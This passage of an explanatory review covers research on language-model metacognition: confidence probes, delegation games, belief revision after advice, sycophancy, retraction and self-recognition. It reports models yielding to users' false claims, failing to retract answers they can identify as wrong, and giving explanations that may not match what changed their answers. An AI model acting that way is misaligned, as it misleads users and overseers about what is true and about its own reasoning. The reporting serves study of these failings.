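where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, *−Σ p log p*. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, *log M*, when all the options are equally likely. Consistency therefore runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a model that always picks the same option.

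Suppose the station question offers four dates. A model gives a probability of 0.90 to 1874, 0.05 to 1878 and 0.025 to each of the other two, but the station opened in 1878. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.092 + 0.092, or about 0.43. The maximum for four options is 1.39, so consistency is 1 − 0.43/1.39, or about 0.69. Accuracy is 0.05, the probability the model gave to 1878. If the station had opened in 1874 instead, accuracy would be 0.90 and consistency would still be 0.69, because the consistency formula doesn't depend on which option is right.

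On science and medicine, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on medical specialities that its training had not covered, its confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the expected score from guessing randomly among four options, although a model that always picks the same wrong option scores close to zero.

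Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The held-out arithmetic problems lay between the training problems in difficulty, whereas a held-out subject such as philosophy or ophthalmology differed greatly from the training subjects. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained copies on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the farther a question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

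They call tracking accuracy a third-person form of metacognition because a copy learns from examples how well the original model does on certain kinds of question, as an outside observer could. Training in effect stores a record of the model's performance in the weights, and that record is a poor guide to unfamiliar subjects. They call tracking consistency a first-person form because the copy detects how concentrated the model's own beliefs are. This ability appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. It also persisted when they moved the probe to the middle of the network, so the probe was not simply reading the answer probabilities from the output.

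Consistency tracking is therefore a plausible case of access to an internal state. But the researchers did not show that the access is privileged, because they ran no outside-observer control. They also tested only small models.

### Judging models by their choices

A trained probe does not show what a model in ordinary use does with information about its own uncertainty. Researchers cannot ask an animal to rate its confidence, so they let it skip trials and see which ones it skips. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

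In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a simulated teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it would have got wrong.

A model could do well at choosing which questions to delegate by picking those that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between having answered a question correctly before and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Delegation correlated more strongly with how the model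 had spread its probability over the options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that the spread of a model's answers is easier to detect than whether they are correct.

Visible signs of difficulty often predicted a model's choices to delegate at least as well as its own record did, and some models misused these signs. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they did better than average on such questions. Other models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an internal signal. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned its team a better score than the stronger partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

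The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong, and is asked for a different one. A model that can predict its answer can avoid repeating it. Because any change of wording can alter a model's answers, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model is told that its earlier response was lost in transmission.

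Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half of the additional changes that perfect self-prediction would have produced. Some could have done this without predicting their own answers, for example by answering more randomly. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results Ackerman could not explain in such ways on both of the question sets used for this analysis. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, shows that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it moved to its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random pick among the three remaining options.

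The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure about, and they tended to repeat their firmest ones. This suggests that they were not anticipating their answers as a person might, because their firmest answers should then have been the easiest to predict and avoid.

### Whether confidence drives behaviour

The games show that models' choices correlate with their uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to establish that the uncertainty causes the choices. They first had models answer 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again but let the models decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. The confidence recorded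 in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty or any measured feature of its wording.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged its activations separately for 25 questions on which it was right and confident and 25 on which it was right but unconfident. They then added or subtracted the difference between these averages while the model processed 500 new questions, pushing it towards high or low confidence. Gemma declined 28% of the new questions when left alone, 66.5% when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

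This is good evidence that something in those activations controls whether the model answers, but it is less clear that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the direction they added may have partly represented a readiness to answer, regardless of the model's confidence in the answer. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers measured the model's confidence before giving it the option to decline, but that result is only a correlation.

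Gemma's confidence was also a weak guide to whether it was right. As the researchers raised its confidence from low to high, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59% to 54%. These figures imply that it got about half of the additional questions right, so at low confidence it had been declining many questions it could answer. A probe on its activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence drives the decision to decline, and that the model has no privileged access to whether its answer is correct.

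A model can also act on confidence that has no basis. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, studied models that write out their reasoning and then either answer a question or call a tool for help. Just before the end of the reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let the model continue. The text before that sentence was the same in both conditions.

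Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, sentences expressing doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with sentences expressing confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. Saxena and Upadhyay then checked whether the sentences had changed the right decisions. They counted a change as well targeted if the model then called the tool on a question it could not answer alone, or answered a question it could answer without the tool. A median of 42% of the changes met this test, only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been random.

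Results varied around the average, and Qwen3-4B beat the random figure by almost 19 points on one task. The measure also gives low scores to models that follow the inserted sentence, since one that always did what the sentence implied would match the random figure by definition. The models may still have had some sense of their own limits. In 17 of 18 cases, the open-weight models called the tool more often on questions they could not answer even without an inserted sentence, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. But they made little use of such information when a sentence inserted into their reasoning pointed the other way, so evidence that confidence drives behaviour doesn't establish that the confidence is well founded.

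### Comparing a model's activations with another's

If a model's activations contain special information about whether it will answer correctly, they should predict this better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations from before any answer, taken either from that model or from a different model reading the same question.

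On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. This comparison is a version of the outside-observer control, and the result suggests that the probes mostly detect how hard a question is. But Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the comparison missed a real advantage, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on Gemma's activations could therefore predict Llama's success fairly well by detecting whether Gemma would succeed.

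They therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it reflected whether the model had retrieved the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

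The factual advantage is small. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual question sets and less reliable on the third. The published figures imply that on these two sets, probes on a model's own activations reached AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57, little better than chance. Selecting questions on which the models disagree makes the other model's activations misleading, because a sign that Gemma will succeed is then a sign that Llama will fail. Some of the advantage may therefore come from probes on the other model's activations doing worse than usual. Even so, activations would carry some information specific to the model they come from, which agrees with the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022.

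Models that process images have not shown a similar advantage in predicting which kinds of task they are bad at. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), probes on a model's own activations predicted its weaknesses no better than probes on other models' activations.

### Confident, consistent errors

Language models can detect a conflict between competing answers on almost any subject, which makes it the kind of uncertainty they detect most generally. If a model's first-order states support both 1874 and 1878 as the answer, for example, its activations can reflect the conflict, and its behaviour often responds to it. A model can also learn that it does badly on a certain kind of question, but mainly when it has been trained on records of its own performance on similar questions. For factual questions, it may also have a faint signal of whether it has retrieved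 the answer.

None of these reliably reveals an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the model learned a wrong opening date, 1874, from many websites that had copied it. It gives 1874 however someone phrases the question, and has no strong alternative answer. Inside the network, retrieving a well-learned false date may be no different from retrieving a true one. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that when models retrieve incorrect knowledge, their internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the inside, and that people may be in a similar position. They cite Caziot and Mamassian (2021), who found that people's confidence in their perceptual judgments reflects how consistent those judgments are more closely than how accurate they are.

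Suppose a model consistently gives 1874 as the date of a small-town station, and the date is wrong. Detecting the error requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a page from a local history. Asking the same question 100 times would not expose the error, since the model would answer 1874 every time. Better calibration would not expose it either. If one in ten of the dates that the model gives this consistently is wrong, a calibrated model will assign 90% confidence to all ten, and the user will still not know which one to check. A log showing that the model does badly on small-town stations would lower its confidence in its right dates along with its wrong ones.

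## Revising a claim after contrary evidence

A page from a local history can show that a date is wrong even if a model gives it every time. But local histories also contain mistakes, so the model has to judge how much the page should change its confidence in the date.

### How far a credence should move

For credences, Bayes' rule gives the answer. Its odds form is

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

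The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose the station opened in either 1874 or 1878, and the model's credence in 1874 is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says 1878. The adviser would say this with probability 0.3 if the true date were 1874 and 0.7 if it were 1878, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7. The posterior odds are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, which makes the new credence in 1874 12/19, or about 0.63. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. If its credence fell twice as far, to about 0.46, it would switch to 1878, which would be reasonable only if the adviser were right more than 80% of the time. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as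 the standard for how far language models should shift their beliefs.

The standard theory of how to change all-or-nothing beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, revision adds a belief and gives up whatever conflicts with it, while contraction removes a belief without accepting its opposite. A model revises its beliefs when it accepts 1878 from the local history. If it instead drops 1874 because the only source for that date has turned out to be unreliable, it contracts them, and should then answer "I don't know".

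### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much models revise their answers after receiving advice. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In a second prompt, they gave it advice said to come from another language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They invented this adviser so that they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

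Researchers could not run this experiment on people, because people remember their answers. Gemma could not remember an answer hidden from it, but the researchers still had a record of its confidence in that answer.

Across all the conditions, Gemma changed its first answer on 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose although it had received no new information.

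Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. It switched answers on 85% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues divided the change in Gemma's confidence in its first answer by the change that Bayes' rule required, so a ratio of 1 means its confidence changed by the right amount. With the answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for agreeing advice. In the station example, a ratio of 2.58 would take the model from 0.80 to about 0.37, when it should have stopped at 0.63. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it, which masked some of the overreaction. When they subtracted the average boost, they got a ratio of 2.0.

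The table gives the average gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the Bayesian figure. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The +0.09 for opposing advice comes from two large errors that mostly cancel out, so it is not evidence of fairly good updating. The −0.30 is a useful check on the ratios, which can become very large when Bayes' rule requires only a tiny change.

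A Bayesian would change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded its confidence in that answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%. The 50% case is the hardest to defend, because the prompt stated that 50% was random chance, so the advice carried no information.

Further experiments tested why Gemma tended to keep its answers when they were visible. It was not just copying them, because when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one on an easy task, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. The tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma therefore treats an answer differently when the conversation presents it as Gemma's own. This does not require Gemma to recognise the answer, because the prompt calls it "your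 original answer".

GPT-4o and the larger version of Gemma 3 showed both biases, but these are all older models, and not even all of them overreact. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), models often moved their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough.

### When support disappears

People also withdraw evidence. Suppose a model accepts the date 1874 because a guidebook and a plaque both give it, and the user then points out that the guidebook describes another town. The plaque still supports 1874, so the model should keep its answer. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, handles such cases by storing the justifications for each belief and checking which still hold.

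Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open-weight language models could revise a claim after contrary evidence. In their simplest task, the user gives the model the scores of three candidates and states that candidate B has priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. The user then withdraws the statement about B's priority and asks again. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice.

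All ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. A model could do well on the changing cases by always dropping B and picking the best of the rest, so the 93.1% is weak evidence that the models reassessed anything. The models also differed widely when the answer should stay the same, with Llama-3.1-8B keeping the right answer 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B 17%.

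The same pattern appeared in two tests of logical reasoning but not in a test of tracking changing situations. Letting the models write a short explanation first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. In some of these explanations, the models misread the withdrawal as ruling out the candidate. This may partly be because, in ordinary conversation, someone who takes back a reason and repeats the question is often hinting that the answer was wrong.

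Telling models to review the remaining evidence made them better at keeping correct answers by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tests. Fine-tuning on the candidate task produced a gain of 44.5 points on that task, but only 2 to 6 points on the other tests. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned mostly how to do the task, and much less about checking what still supports a conclusion.

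### Correct feedback that does not work

Models can also fail to correct their answers when they should. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave five models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the right answer, which it had been given, sometimes with a worked solution. The models usually improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, even the best models were 15 to 25 percentage points below that level.

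Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the task, 62.8% to 100% of these errors were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. Neither the models' initial confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained this resistance to feedback.

Some of these failures may not be resistance, because a model could accept that a step in its proof is wrong and still be unable to repair it. The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of resistance, because a model could eventually find the answer by ruling out the options it had already tried. Models often went back to the same one or two options. When the researchers filtered out earlier wrong answers, accuracy improved but still fell short.

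This is compatible with Gemma's overreaction to advice. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the adviser supplied an alternative answer, and Gemma only had to adopt it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the model received feedback but had to find an alternative itself. Models may be too quick to accept an answer they are given and still be poor at working out a new one from criticism.

Models also do not always withdraw answers that they can identify as wrong. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), three open-weight models retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers, although their replies to separate verification questions showed that they could identify these answers as wrong.

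### Evidence and pressure

A model that changes its answer may be responding to evidence or giving in to an insistent user. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure these separately. They define unsupported yielding as abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees without offering new information, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Llama-3.1-8B yielded in 70.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 17.1%, but both corrected more than half of their wrong answers when given a reference note.

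Even a bare assertion can be weak evidence. If the user is right about such dates 60% of the time, one objection should lower a credence of 0.80 to about 0.73. Repeating the objection should have no further effect, since a stubborn user would repeat it whether or not it was correct.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that when models defer to users' false beliefs, they are mostly treating the user's word as evidence and giving it too much weight. They added false claims to questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 would otherwise answer correctly. The models followed a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's. It made little difference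 whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

Making a model yield less can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected some that it should have adopted. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pushback. On a fact-checking dataset, the training cut yielding by 33 percentage points and rational updating by about 50.

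How often a model yields also depends on whether it can check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push wrong answers on eight recent models for three turns, with reasoning switched off. By the end, the models had conceded well-known facts in only 1.3% of conversations, but hard logic puzzles in 29.7%. On the hard puzzles, they conceded 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Two of the models were also tested with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded any of the hard puzzles.

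When a model seems to give in to social pressure, it may therefore often be deferring because it doesn't know the answer. Reasoning is less likely to help with an obscure opening date, because a model can't work out the date from clues in the question.

### Revising without knowing it

Changing an answer does not require a self-model. A program could store a single number, 0.80, apply Bayes' rule when advice arrives, and overwrite the number with 0.63. It would revise correctly, but it couldn't report its earlier credence or even that it had changed. Gemma was in a similar position when its first answer was hidden from the conversation. It reversed that answer on 85% of trials after opposing advice.

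If a model knows that it has revised a belief, it should be able to do some things that this program cannot:

- state its earlier credence correctly;
- name what changed it;
- predict beforehand what evidence would change it;
- restore the earlier credence when someone retracts that evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's earlier credence, so they could have tested whether the model could state it, but they did not ask. A visible answer of "b" shows which option the model chose but not how sure it was. To pass such a test, a model would have to report the recorded figure more accurately than a second model that read the same conversation.

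Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a simpler test of whether models could identify the answer they had given. Fifteen models chose the better of two responses and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other response. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only a label without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the label was still in the conversation. The test did not cover confidence, and even a perfect score would show only that a model can check a transcript.

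To test whether a model can name what changed its answer, researchers could rerun the conversation with parts removed. Suppose the user insists on 1878 and pastes in the local history, and the model switches and credits the local history. If it also switches when the user insists without providing the history, its explanation is doubtful, like those of the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. The experiments on advice and withdrawn support did not check explanations in this way. *DERELAB* (2026) found that several models correctly said new information weakened a conclusion but still endorsed the conclusion in the same turn. These responses may be consistent, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.63 also weakens a conclusion without overturning it. Still, a model's correct description of the effect of some evidence doesn't prove that the model changed its mind because of it.

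Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested prediction more directly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They had seven models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a house with a given floor area and number of rooms cost more than $1.5 million. They ran each model on every combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answer would change. They then asked the model to alter the features of a case so that it would give the opposite answer, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

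The models' suggested changes nearly always worked, but usually because they were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, often proposed the largest house in the dataset, and anyone could have guessed that o3 would call that house expensive. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On a similar task about people's incomes, this request lowered their success rate from 97% to 36%. On average, they found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

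*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming edits that change their own decisions, but it warns against treating this ability as direct access to their reasoning. Both studies altered the original question, whereas the condition "unless you show me a source" is about evidence that arrives later.

Restoring an earlier credence requires some record of what changed it. Someone who knows that the adviser's opinion multiplied the odds by 3/7 can divide the odds by 3/7 and return from a credence of 0.63 to 0.80, but the program that overwrote its number can't do this. AGM contraction would not bring back 1874 either, because it only removes beliefs. Park and colleagues did not test restoration. They withdrew the support for a model's first answer, so there was no earlier belief to return to.

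In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about their race and gender. They then gave the models this information and asked what the models would have decided without it. If a model could undo the information's influence, its answer should have matched the one it gave when it didn't have the information.

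Instead, the question moved both models further from their uninformed answers. Christian and Mazor measured the difference between each model's scores for "yes" and "no". When GPT-4.1 was told the person's race and gender, this measure differed from its uninformed value by 3.85 on average. When it was asked to answer as if it had not been told, the measure differed by 9.24. For Qwen, the change from the uninformed value grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

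The researchers also gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, so a model could leave out the person's race and gender and see what the copy decided. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without the information. A model could recover its earlier view of the station in the same way, by asking a copy that has never seen the local history. The answer would depend on how the model responds without that history, so it could count as self-knowledge in the weaker sense. However, anyone with access to the model could ask the same question.

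## Whether a record of past statements can ground self-knowledge

A model that questions a fresh copy of itself is producing new evidence about its own conduct. More often, a system has to rely on evidence that someone has already saved, such as a transcript, a log or notes from earlier sessions. The case for counting what it learns from such a record as self-knowledge has three premises:

1. People learn much about themselves by observing their own conduct.
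2. A system with a record of its past statements has the same kind of evidence about itself.
3. Sound inference from good evidence yields knowledge.

If all three are true, a system can come to know things about itself by reading its record.

The first premise is fairly safe. Bem and Carruthers built theories on it, but it doesn't depend on those theories. A man who has missed the last six deadlines he set himself can learn from this how reliable his promises about deadlines are. He still knows this even if a friend who had kept count could have told him the same thing.

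The second premise is true with qualifications. A transcript is more exact than human memory, and few people could list the last hundred dates they gave and say how many were right. But people can also draw on feelings and inner speech, while a record contains only what the software saved. If a model switched between 1874 and 1878 in its hidden reasoning and the software kept only the final answer, the record shows no sign of the uncertainty.

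The third premise is hard to deny, but the argument needs one more step. A model can infer from a log of past answers that whatever system gave them is right about 80% of the time. To conclude "I am right about 80% of the time", it must also know that it is that system.

### The trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the sack in his cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

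Perry argues that no description can replace the word "I" here. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would also need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not fit him, since he could have shaved and gone to a different shop, then forgotten both. The word "now" raises the same problem. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his chair until he believes that it starts now.

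In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) adapts an example from Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then loses his memory from an injury. If the soldier later read a complete and accurate account of those deeds, he could learn everything in it about the hero without learning that he was the hero.

A model could have a log of its past statements without knowing that the log is its own. If the log shows that "assistant 7" gets only 60% of railway dates right, the model can work out that assistant 7 should hedge. But this gives it a reason to hedge its own answers only if it believes it is assistant 7. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same log twice, labelled once as its own and once as another system's, and checking whether its stated confidence changes only in the first case.

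In the advice experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 tended to stick to an answer only when it was labeled in the prompt as its own. Chat software routinely supplies such labels by marking which parts of a conversation came from the assistant. The label provides the missing step in the argument, but the model's conclusion is then only as reliable as the label.

### Whose record is it?

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models cannot introspect, partly because introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that persists. On Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires, provided that these have the right kind of cause. Zakharova follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch in finding nothing comparable in a language model. Different data centres may process different steps of a single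 conversation, and the steps are linked by a text that the model rereads each time.

Zakharova accepts that current systems carry memories from one conversation to the next, but denies that a written record is enough to make a subject. A fictional character's diary doesn't create a person who can introspect, however detailed it is.

Defenders of records can reply that, unlike entries in a fictional diary, an agent's notes result from what happened in one session and affect what the agent does in the next. (An agent here is a language model that software runs repeatedly, with tools and a memory, in pursuit of a goal.) Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agent memory as state that we interpret as part of the agent's continuing identity, including its beliefs, commitments and goals. The notes create causal links between earlier and later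 beliefs, which are roughly the sort of links that Parfit's account requires.

The two sides disagree about whether notes are the right kind of link, and more memory would not obviously settle the disagreement. Zakharova wants internal, integrated connections, and notes are external text. Copying also makes the reply harder to defend. Foster asks which of two copies of an agent is the original, and treats identity as an open problem.

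The argument from records can avoid most of this dispute, because it does not claim that reading a record is introspection. It does need the record to be good evidence about the system now reading it. If the weights and instructions have not changed since the software made the log, past accuracy on railway dates is a reasonable guide to present accuracy, whether or not we call the system a persisting subject. If a developer replaces the model and keeps the log, the 80% figure still describes the old model, but the new model should not adopt it without further evidence.

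Zakharova also objects that language models can be wrong about whose states they are describing. Shoemaker held that introspection cannot go wrong in this way. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but cannot sensibly think, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" On a view that goes back to Gareth Evans, this is because the information could only be about the person who has it. But a model that infers from a sentence about elephants that its temperature is high could make the same inference from another model's sentence, so whether the high temperature is its own remains an open question. A person who rereads a muddled paragraph and concludes that its writer was anxious can likewise wonder whether the anxiety was their own, even if they wrote the paragraph.

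Models do seem to confuse themselves with other models more broadly. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions, which they call "a generic prior in first-person clothing", were stable but fitted other models about as well.

Zakharova is right that a conclusion drawn from a record can be about the wrong system, but such a conclusion can still be knowledge. Perry could have been wrong about whose sugar it was, and he still came to know that it was his. The objection does show that reading a record falls short of introspection as Shoemaker understood it. A system can still gain self-knowledge in the weaker sense if it reliably identifies which records are its own, and researchers can measure whether it does.

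### Telling one's own words from the user's

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two models from Meta's Llama family, all open-weight. In half of the trials, the user supplied a pair of words and the model repeated the second. In the other half, the user supplied one word and the model made up a second. The model then had to say where the second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

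When the question came in the same trial, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. The words were still in view, so this required little more than looking back. A model that always answered "mine" would also have scored 100%, and some models did tend to give that answer. In one version of the task, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly attributed only 48% of the user's words to the user.

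Many of the errors on the user's words began when the model wrote a different word from the one it had been asked to repeat. It then often called that word its own, which is not clearly a mistake, since the model had produced it.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. In some runs, they received feedback throughout, including whether each judgment about a word's source was right. The table gives the average accuracy across the six models. The last column is the simple average of the other two.

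| Condition | User's words | Model's own words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, no feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Delay, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

With two possible answers, 38.5% is worse than guessing. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart and tended to attribute words to the user. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a *d′* for telling them apart of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

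Feedback removed the tendency to credit the user but left average accuracy almost unchanged. Its effects varied widely between models. After 10 pairs with feedback, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had a *d′* of −0.95, which means it systematically attributed its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. It must have detected some difference between them to reverse them so consistently.

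Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate with feedback after 10 pairs, reaching a *d′* of 2.3, but the AUROC for its confidence fell to 0.34, meaning that it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among the user's words alone, its confidence became more informative. Across all six models, confidence was on average 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale.

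The pairs and the questions were in one conversation, so in principle a model could have checked who had supplied each word. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, and if that was too short for the whole conversation, the earliest pairs would have been cut off. The models are also well behind current ones. Most of the models in Wu's test rejected false reports of what they had chosen. Still, the results show that a model won't necessarily use a record correctly just because it is in the conversation.

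### Recognising one's own writing

A system might recognise an unlabelled note as its own by the style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", because it relies on regularities in the text and not on memory of writing it. The evidence on whether models can do this is contested.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) introduced two of the standard tests of self-recognition, and GPT-4 scored 73.5% at recognising its own summaries. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes other positive results, including a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text. But Davidson and colleagues (2024) tested ten models and found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. The models seemed to pick the answer they judged best. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also treats judgments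 of quality as a rival explanation for apparent self-recognition, and describes its analyses controlling for quality as preliminary.

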